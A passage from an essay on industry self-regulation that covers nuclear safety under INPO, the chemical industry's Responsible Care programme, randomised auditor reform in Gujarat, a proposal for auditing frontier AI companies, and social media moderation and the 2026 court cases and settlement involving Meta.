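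The commission insisted that the new institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stronger safety rules. In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The Center accredits outside firms that audit companies' safety systems, and it collects and shares data on incidents. It didn't adopt the core of INPO's model, in which INPO's own teams grade every site and chief executives answer to each other for the results. Unlike the American Petroleum Institute, INPO doesn't lobby, because it thinks it would lose its credibility if it promoted nuclear power.

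### Why nuclear power was a favourable case

The American nuclear industry was small. By 2011 it had only 26 operating utilities, so their chief executives could fit in one room and a company could not cut corners without the others noticing. The utilities also ran similar equipment that could fail in similar ways, so an engineer from one plant could recognise bad practice at another, and a warning about one plant's valves was useful to the rest.

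The utilities also had little reason to fear helping each other. In 1979, most of them sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so they didn't lose customers by helping a neighbour become safer. They could usually recover the cost of safety work through those prices.

From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold power in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety at the sold reactors improved after the sales. In a shorter article, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, she explains that owners in a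 competitive market want to avoid incidents because shutdowns are expensive.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai disputed the improvement. After correcting what they saw as problems with the earlier data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Neither result supports the fear that competition would make the plants less safe. But both groups of reactors belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so the comparison can't show what competition would do without those organizations. Hausman also cautioned in 2014 that some ageing plants might struggle to stay profitable in the long run, which could change their owners' incentives.

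Judging by the Peach Bottom case, a strong public regulator is the hardest feature to do without, but oversight is now getting lighter. NRC staff have proposed cutting the number of procedures in their basic inspection programme from 47 to 30, and since July 2025 inspectors have checked only the minimum number of samples. INPO made its visits more flexible in 2021, and a visit to a good plant may now involve a core team of four. Larger international peer reviews, with about 18 to 25 people, still take place between these visits, and INPO monitors plant data continuously.

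INPO justifies the lighter inspections by pointing to the industry's record, which is the best it has ever been. But the earlier, heavier inspections may be part of the reason for that record. If another plant declines as Peach Bottom did, fewer inspectors will be there to notice, and its managers may again ignore INPO until the NRC steps in.

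## Free riding, sanctions and paid auditors

American chemical companies had much the same reason to police each other as nuclear operators did. After the gas leak at Bhopal, one company's accident cost its rivals money. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry also fell, from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a safety and environmental code named Responsible Care. But researchers later compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies and found no sign that the code had reduced it.

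Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had thought the chemical industry might be one of the few where self-regulation could serve the public, because it was dominated by large multinationals that could afford to change and couldn't hide accidents such as explosions. But he also warned that investors wanted quick profits and that smaller companies didn't share all the interests of the large ones behind the code.

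### A code without penalties

The association required all its members, about 180 firms that made most of the industry's output, to adopt Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

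Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was one reason for this leniency. Deterring a free rider in the earlier five-firm example took an expected penalty of more than $30 million a year, but under Responsible Care the expected penalty was close to zero.

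Expulsion might not have hurt firms much anyway. Jennifer Nash, who compared the codes of several American trade associations, points out that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. King and Lenox counted only 130 members among about 1,500 chemical firms in 1990, although those members owned roughly a third of the plants. Every nuclear operator, by contrast, belonged to INPO.

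The code could still have worked without penalties. Executives might embarrass laggards at the association's many meetings, managers might come to care more about pollution, and companies might learn from each other how to cut waste cheaply. King and Lenox tested whether these effects were enough.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, so they could see what companies did before and after the programme began.

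The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because the inventory includes both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food colouring. Adding up pounds would have been misleading. A chemical counted for more if a smaller spill of it triggers an emergency report. That threshold ranges from one pound for the most toxic chemicals to 5,000 pounds for the mildest. The researchers then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit that year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a fall in the score from one year to the next counted as an improvement.

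Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over these years, so members could truthfully report large cuts, but they had also been making cuts before the programme. From 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. One possible explanation is that the programme led campaigners and regulators to turn their attention to non-members.

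These results had weaknesses. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. The data on changes in output were also poor. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

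A bigger problem is that firms chose whether to join. If the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, the programme would look useless even if it helped them cut it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this by relying on the fact that a firm joins on behalf of all its plants. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then joins as well, although the pressure in New Jersey gives it no direct reason to pollute less. Comparing plants that joined for such reasons with similar plants outside the programme gives a better estimate of the programme's effect. The method would fail if cleaning up one plant made it much cheaper for a firm to clean up its others.

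In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants emitted about 20 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants outside the programme. After the correction, the difference shrank to between 3 and 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The final version, published in 2013 with 3,278 plants, estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to about four years of reductions.

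The two versions differ, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure. But neither found an average reduction, and the early version's margin of error allowed for a cut of at most 2 percent. In that version, the programme clearly reduced pollution per employee at about 1 percent of members' plants.

### A better result on accidents

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that participation cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3 percent.

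That estimate is shaky. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, count accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members had more of these than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The 69.3 percent therefore depends on a model of how many accidents members would have had without the programme. One would expect that rate to be higher than the non-members', because members' plants tended to be larger and more polluting, but the model puts it at 4.31 per 100 plants, nearly four times the non-members' actual rate.

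The researchers also ran the model on only those accidents that involved chemical leaks, high pressure, fires, explosions or violations of safety rules related to the code. Without the programme, the model predicts 6.70 of these per 100 plants, which can't be right if there would have been only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. Both estimates are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than usual.

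Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. They estimated that the programme reduced accidents by 0.66 per 100 plants a year. Members' actual rate was 1.59, so this is a cut of just under 30 percent from what the rate would otherwise have been, worth about $180 million a year in avoided losses. Matching can't account for differences that the data don't record, such as how much managers already cared about safety. Still, this is the more believable estimate, and it suggests that Responsible Care may well have prevented some accidents.

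Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to differences in cost to explain how the same programme could have reduced accidents but not pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs. Managers can often prevent accidents just by being more attentive, and workers will help because they don't want to get hurt. Cutting toxic releases usually means buying equipment or redesigning the production process. The law didn't limit several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a firm often gained nothing by releasing less of them.

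This fits the difference between shared and externalised harm. An explosion damages the firm's own plant and frightens investors in its rivals, whereas routine emissions drift over the neighbours and rarely make the news. It also fits Braithwaite's prediction that voluntary programmes would mostly stop the violations that already cost companies money. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offered this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it separately.

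### Who joins, and what they do afterwards

A safety badge can mislead the public in two ways. Under adverse selection, poor performers join a scheme because they have the most to gain from looking like everybody else. Under moral hazard, firms make less effort after joining, because the badge protects them from criticism and nobody checks what they do.

Suppose plants outside a programme cut their emissions from 100 tonnes a year to 90. If plants that join cut theirs from 120 tonnes to 108, the programme has attracted dirtier plants but hasn't made them worse, since both groups cut by 10 percent. If members instead cut from 100 tonnes to only 95, joining has made them relax their efforts. An observer who looked only at the later year would see members polluting more in both cases and couldn't tell which had happened.

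Testing for adverse selection requires looking at firms before they join. King and Lenox found that members in 1990 polluted more than other firms, even after allowing for size and line of business. But the association had imposed the code on companies that already belonged, so this doesn't show that dirtier firms joined to improve their image. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they also polluted more than those that stayed out. Some may have joined to deflect criticism of their pollution, and others to get help reducing it.

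The evidence for adverse selection is stronger than the evidence for moral hazard. Moral hazard should make a firm perform worse after joining than it otherwise would have, but King and Lenox found no significant change in firms that joined or left. The main evidence for moral hazard is Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's final estimate that joining raised pollution by 15.9 percent. Their early version suggests adverse selection instead, since most of the original 20 percent gap disappeared once they accounted for which firms had joined.

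A scheme can keep out poor performers by testing firms before they join and expelling those that fail later. But to stop members from reducing their efforts, it has to keep checking them and penalize bad results.

### Certification without results

The association did eventually bring in outside checks. Andrew King told Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. When Lenox presented a follow-up in 2002, an industry representative replied that "a modernized management system" had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

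The old codes had also lost much of their purpose. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in the original programme, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Under the new system, which started in 2005, accredited auditing firms visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and must renew their certificates every three years. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting goals and tracking progress, but they don't hold it to any particular level of emissions.

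The published version of that research, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares how emissions changed at members' plants after certification became compulsory with how they changed at other chemical plants over the same period. It found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average.

Accidents didn't measurably fall either. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made the same kind of comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

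These results don't prove that outside audits are useless. The auditors were checking management systems, and a company can have an excellent system for tracking its emissions but still decide not to cut them.

The industry still presents the audits as a strength. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo them, and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017. But the figures cover only members and, as in the 1990s, a fall among members is little evidence that the programme works unless it is larger than the fall among non-members.

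### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. The best test of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants hired their own auditors for the yearly audits they had to submit to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial conducted with the regulator.

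The trial covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers remeasured about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit.

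Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too were more truthful under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from the honesty or skill of particular auditors.

Emissions at plants in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is stronger evidence than anything on Responsible Care, because the researchers decided at random which plants got the new system, so dirty plants couldn't choose to stay out.

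The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed, but they probably reinforce each other. If a false report wins an auditor $10,000 in future business, and a second measurement exposes one false report in five, lying is unprofitable only if the auditor loses more than $50,000 when caught. If the company no longer chooses the auditor, a false report wins no future business, and even a small penalty may be enough. Companies, rather than taxpayers, can still pay for audits as long as their money goes through a pool and doesn't buy them a choice of auditor.

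Gujarat's plants also had a regulator that could punish them. If the readings had gone only to a trade association that never expelled a member, better audits might have made the records more accurate without reducing pollution.

### From smokestacks to AI models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these lessons to companies that build the most capable AI models. It proposes that outside experts use non-public information to verify the companies' safety and security claims. Several authors work for organisations that test AI models and might gain from more demand for audits, but the proposal is unusually specific.

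| Check | What happens without it | Proposal for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Companies look for a lenient auditor | Standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping around |
| Payment | The auditor depends on pleasing its client | Public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff change sides, and research into other ways to pay |
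| Access | The auditor sees only what the company shows | Secure access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff |
| Re-checking | False or outdated reports go unnoticed | A body that audits the auditors, and findings that expire when the facts behind them change |
| Publication | Outsiders can't tell which companies did badly | Public summaries, with full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators |
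| Expulsion | A bad result costs nothing | Loss of accreditation for bad auditors, and audit requirements in government contracts for AI companies |

Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, so that readers know how much they can learn from an audit. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and are mostly limited to judging a particular system. This level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI in general. At the second level, auditors see more private information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and examine risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

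The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. So even a well-run audit today can't check an AI company's claims as reliably as a second measurement could check a smokestack's emissions in Gujarat.

Payment is the least developed part of the proposal. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. In the Gujarat trial, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool worked. AI companies aren't using this method. Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor. A central pool would be easy to set up for a handful of developers, but random assignment would do less good if only a few auditors had the necessary skills, because a developer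 could soon get to know all of them.

Re-checking an AI system would also be harder than re-checking a chimney, where an engineer can take a new reading and compare it with a legal limit. An AI company may change its model or the software around it soon after an audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. So they want automated monitoring between deeper reviews, and a new review after a major release or serious incident. Auditors would also set their own tests, because a company that knows the test in advance can prepare for it.

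Expulsion works as a sanction only if the company loses something it can't get elsewhere. A nuclear operator that left INPO would have trouble with its insurer, but a chemical company that left its trade association could keep selling chemicals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits in their contracts with AI companies, especially in health and defence, and require those companies to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. These measures would put pressure on companies that want government business, but a developer that could do without it could still refuse the audits and insurance.

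Published safety data helps people judge the audit scheme as well as the companies in it. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report their toxic releases, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. If unaudited AI companies don't publish safety data comparable to that of audited ones, researchers won't be able to tell whether the audits made companies any safer.

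## Harm that falls on outsiders: social media content moderation

Social media companies moderate content by deciding which posts to remove, hide or promote. In the United States, they write nearly all the rules for this themselves. Their record resembles that of the chemical industry, which seems to have done better at preventing accidents than at cutting pollution.

### Which harms cost the platform money

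Spam drives users away, and few companies want their adverts next to a video of a beheading. Facebook would act on both without any law or campaign, because it earns nearly all its money from advertising.

Compulsive use is different because it brings in money. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, drew a diagram in May 2020 in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. Users who spend less time on the apps see fewer adverts. An internal presentation from August 2022 put 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users in the group whose behaviour suggested problematic use. *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), a statement from the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, describes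 young people's attention as the inventory that Meta sells.

Harassment falls somewhere between spam and compulsive use, because the victim may leave but a fight also keeps other people watching. A former elementary school principal told the New Mexico court that she spent school hours reporting problems to Instagram when she should have been in classrooms or supervising lunch, and Meta didn't pay for her time.

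Teenagers on Instagram are users, so they aren't outsiders in the way a factory's neighbours are. But they don't pay for the app, and they can't easily leave it if all their friends are there. Much of the harm also reaches people who may never have opened the app, such as parents, teachers and police. At the New Mexico trial, Meta compared its platforms to a polluting factory, hoping to limit what the judge could order. The judge accepted the comparison and treated the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

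Advertisers can sometimes make a platform lose money when content it hosts harms other people. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest against hate speech, but its revenue that quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier. Maurer's examples of successful private standards depended on a few buyers whose business suppliers needed. Facebook, by contrast, had millions of advertisers, and the hundred largest brought in only about 6 percent of its revenue.

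### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook was the main way most people in Myanmar used the internet. For years before the campaign, soldiers, monks and ordinary users had called the Rohingya dogs and maggots on the site, and some had urged people to kill them.

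Facebook had plenty of warning that its site could fuel violence in Myanmar. In 2014, a false rape accusation that spread on the site set off a riot in Mandalay that killed two people. In 2015, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the part there that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters later found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. In 2018, Reuters still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images on the site attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims.

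Facebook had little revenue at stake in Myanmar. The country had about 18 million Facebook users in 2018. In 2017 Facebook earned about $9 from the average user in Asia and the Pacific, compared with more than $80 in the United States and Canada. At the Asia-Pacific rate, Myanmar would have brought in about $160 million, or 0.4 percent of the company's revenue. The true figure was surely much lower, because the regional average includes rich countries such as Japan and Australia.

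Better moderation in Myanmar would have cost Facebook little. By late 2018, after United Nations investigators had criticised the company and newspapers around the world had covered the criticism, it had about 100 Burmese speakers reviewing posts. If each cost $20,000 a year, an invented but generous figure, the total would be $2 million. Facebook made a profit of nearly $16 billion in 2017, so it could have afforded them earlier. But few of the people in danger were worth much to its advertisers, and none of its big customers had asked for better moderation there.

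Nobody knows how many lives earlier action would have saved. Myanmar's army planned its operations for its own reasons, and the United Nations investigators called for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Facebook accepted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using the site to incite violence, and its revenue rose by 37 percent that year.

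### A board, a shared database and what they can order

Meta's best-known answer to such failures is the Oversight Board, a group of lawyers, journalists, former politicians and other outsiders who have reviewed its moderation decisions since 2020. Meta pays for the board through a trust, so that it can't cut off the money whenever it dislikes a ruling. Users can appeal Meta's decisions on posts to the board, which takes a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals. Meta has promised to carry out the board's decision on each post unless that would break the law.

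The board's wider recommendations don't bind Meta, which only has to reply to them. The board also can't set the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers or change the formula that ranks posts. It depends on Meta for information, and in 2021 it complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave celebrities and politicians gentler treatment. A board like this can correct a bad decision and explain in public why it was bad, but it can do little about a product that harms people without breaking any of Meta's rules.

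The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, has a narrower job. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can turn the file into a hash, a short code that identifies the file, and add the hash to a shared database. Other members can check new uploads against the database and catch copies, including some slightly altered ones, without members sharing the video itself. Each company decides what to do about a match.

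The system had its hardest test in March 2019, when a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. In the next 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video, 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them. It shared hashes for more than 800 versions with the forum. About 300,000 copies still got through on Facebook alone, but the number would have been far higher without automatic matching.

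This is a success for self-regulation, and the incentives help explain it. A massacre video embarrasses every platform that carries it and makes new laws against all of them more likely. No platform loses much revenue by removing it, and sharing a hash costs almost nothing. Even so, the forum can't make a company join or act. After a gunman in Buffalo, New York, broadcast his attack in 2022, the streaming site Twitch ended his stream within two minutes, but a copy on another site, Streamable, had more than three million views before it came down.

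Companies use the same technique against images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere. American law requires platforms to report any they find, so this work isn't purely voluntary. Here too, outsiders end up doing some of the work. The commander of New Mexico's internet crimes unit told the New Mexico First Judicial District Court that his officers needed a warrant to open about 75 percent of Meta's reports, because nobody at Meta had looked at the material. That was a higher rate than for any other platform. He called most of Meta's reports "junk tips".

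### Europe's codes, and the laws that followed

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission, the European Union's executive, on a code for handling hate speech that was already illegal under national laws. They promised to review most valid reports within 24 hours and remove illegal posts. To check compliance, the Commission had civil society groups across Europe report posts for several weeks at a time and record how the companies responded.

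| Results published | Reports assessed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| Mid-2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

Public testing by outsiders, which Responsible Care lacked for years, probably helped the code at first. The removal rate is a weaker measure than the speed of review because the groups sometimes reported posts that were offensive but legal. The share of reports reviewed quickly fell by 26 percentage points in two years, to 64 percent. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter can't explain the fall, because he took over in October 2022 and the last test was that spring. The companies had promised so little that 64 percent still met their commitment.

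A separate code covers disinformation, much of which is legal. Companies signed a first version in 2018 and a stronger one in 2022, including commitments on political adverts, fact-checking and data for researchers. Twitter left in May 2023. The commissioner in charge, Thierry Breton, warned that the company couldn't hide from its legal obligations, but he had no way to keep it in the code. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos.

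The Commission has since attached both codes to the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Signing a code is still voluntary, but the law requires these platforms to assess the risks their services create, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine violators up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. It fined X for misleading users with its blue tick, keeping a poor public archive of adverts, and obstructing researchers, not for how it handled hate speech. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta made it too hard for users to report illegal content. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling and autoplay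 broke the law by encouraging compulsive use. A voluntary code on hate speech or disinformation was unlikely to restrict such features, because platforms profit from them.

Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue. Since July 2025, the Act has required platforms to protect children from harmful material, often by checking ages. The companies Ofcom fined in the law's first year were much smaller than Meta. They included the message board 4chan, fined £20,000, and the pornography company AVS Group, fined £1 million.

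### January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write notes on misleading posts instead. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech and stopped scanning for less serious violations, relying on users to report them. Zuckerberg said Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

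No law prevented Meta from ending the fact-checking programme it had built over eight years, and it needed nobody's permission. That April, the Oversight Board wrote that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published no evidence that it had first examined their effect on human rights. Meta kept fact-checking outside the United States for the time being. X and YouTube had already dropped some of their rules on false claims about Covid-19 or elections.

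Meta's figures for the first three months of 2025 fit both parts of Zuckerberg's prediction. Mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half compared with the previous quarter. On Facebook, the share of views that went to bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, and the share for violent and graphic posts rose to about 0.09 percent. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018.

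The increases are small, but the platform is huge. If three billion people each saw 100 posts a day, a rise of 0.01 percentage points would mean 30 million more views of abusive posts every day. However, a single quarter isn't much evidence of a trend, and an increase this small could partly be chance. The benefit was also real, because bad moderation harms people who lose their accounts by mistake.

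A bigger difficulty is that Meta estimates these shares itself, by checking a sample of views against its own rules. Posts that those rules began to allow in January 2025 therefore stopped counting as harmful. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in New Mexico, testified that Meta's reports measure its ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are. Surveys can produce very different results. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety engineer, told the Senate in 2023 that about one in eight Instagram users under 16 had reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week.

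Campaign groups including GLAAD surveyed about 7,000 users after the changes and reported that most felt less safe. But the groups recruited people who were likely to be worried already, so the survey is weak evidence about users in general. Nobody has yet published a good independent estimate of the changes' effects.

### What American law can reach

Defenders of private moderation argue that the United States may have no alternative. The First Amendment protects most hate speech and most falsehoods, so the government can't order a platform to remove them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The defenders are right about lawful but harmful speech, where the only rules available are private ones that a company may drop at any time.

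The states that sued Meta therefore challenged the design of its products and the truth of its promises. In August 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's attempt to use Section 230 to stop one of these cases before trial (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt*, 2026).

New Mexico's first case reached a jury in February 2026. The state accused Meta of hiding what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children and the harm to their mental health. On 24 March the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The state had asked for about $2 billion. According to KIOS's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026), Meta's shares rose 5 percent in early after-hours trading.

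On 6 August, a judge upheld the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for prevention, screening and other services. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, Meta must also make changes under five years of court supervision, including stricter age checks and no overnight notifications for users under 18. The judge took care not to ban any particular content. The total of $942 million was less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion (Fortune, 2026).

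### Did the platforms make teenagers ill?

Meta's expert witnesses argued that research hasn't established that social media causes mental illness, and many researchers who don't work for Meta would agree. In 2024 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the population.

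The judge preferred the state's experts. One of them, Zachary Ward, estimated that 21 percent of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. To illustrate such an estimate, suppose half of all teenagers use social media heavily, and 30 percent of heavy users are depressed, compared with 20 percent of other teenagers. The overall rate is then 25 percent. If heavy use causes the whole difference, eliminating it would lower the rate to 20 percent, preventing a fifth of all cases. But if depression leads teenagers to use social media heavily, the share of cases caused by heavy use is smaller and could be zero.

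Ward adjusted for other differences that the state's survey recorded, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. The state's experts also relied on studies that followed teenagers over time, and on experiments in which people who cut down on social media became less depressed. The judge decided it was right to weigh all this evidence together, and he found Ward's analysis more thorough than the criticism of it. A civil court only has to decide what is more likely than not. His ruling is a reasonable answer to that question, but it doesn't end the scientific dispute.

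The dispute also matters less for the other half of the case. According to an internal Meta document from June 2019, 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who behaved inappropriately towards children, belonged to teenagers. It doesn't take a population study to see the harm in that, and Meta's engineers could have changed the recommendations. Other companies share the blame, since the court heard that criminals who blackmail children with nude pictures mostly use Snapchat.

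### Fining a company for its promises

New Mexico's second case was about what Meta had told Facebook users. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that jurors found 26 wilful falsehoods on topics including privacy, hate speech and misinformation. On 21 October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about five months of its 2025 profit. According to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, the judge started with the legal maximum of nearly $219.5 billion for 43.9 million violations and reduced the penalty to about $570 per violation.

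After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook data, for instance, Facebook promised to tell users whenever an app had misused their data. According to the order, it did so for only two apps out of thousands. Meta's lawyers replied that such a large fine would be unconstitutional, and that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico had seen or relied on the statements. Meta has signalled that it will appeal, which could take three or four years.

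If the order survives, it gives voluntary rules some legal force. A state can't order Meta to remove hate speech, but it can punish Meta for falsely telling customers that it does. The obvious way to avoid such a penalty is to promise less. Meta's looser rules since January 2025 are easier to keep, so a law against deception may make companies more honest without making their products safer.

### The settlement with the states

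Meta settled the largest case on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California, with 51 attorneys general from states and territories. The judge approved the settlement the same day, according to *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, although the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) called it "proposed". Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, or around 2 percent of its 2025 profit each year, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms.

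Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide like counts from them by default and offer them a feed without personalised recommendations. Some terms set numerical targets, which Responsible Care never did. Meta must answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that Meta's own age checks may mistake no more than 7 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults in the first year and 5 percent in the second.

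An outside auditor will check all this. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the auditor, so Meta can't choose a lenient one on its own. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents, question staff and take concerns directly to the states. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to fix it. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding, but a judge can enforce the settlement itself, unlike the Oversight Board's advice.

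The public will see only summaries of the auditor's reports, and the states apparently have to keep the full versions confidential. IAPP, a privacy association, reports that the auditor will stay for five years, while most of Meta's obligations last ten. Meta also plans a foundation to study teenagers' well-being with data from users who consent. This could help with the scientific dispute if researchers outside Meta control it.

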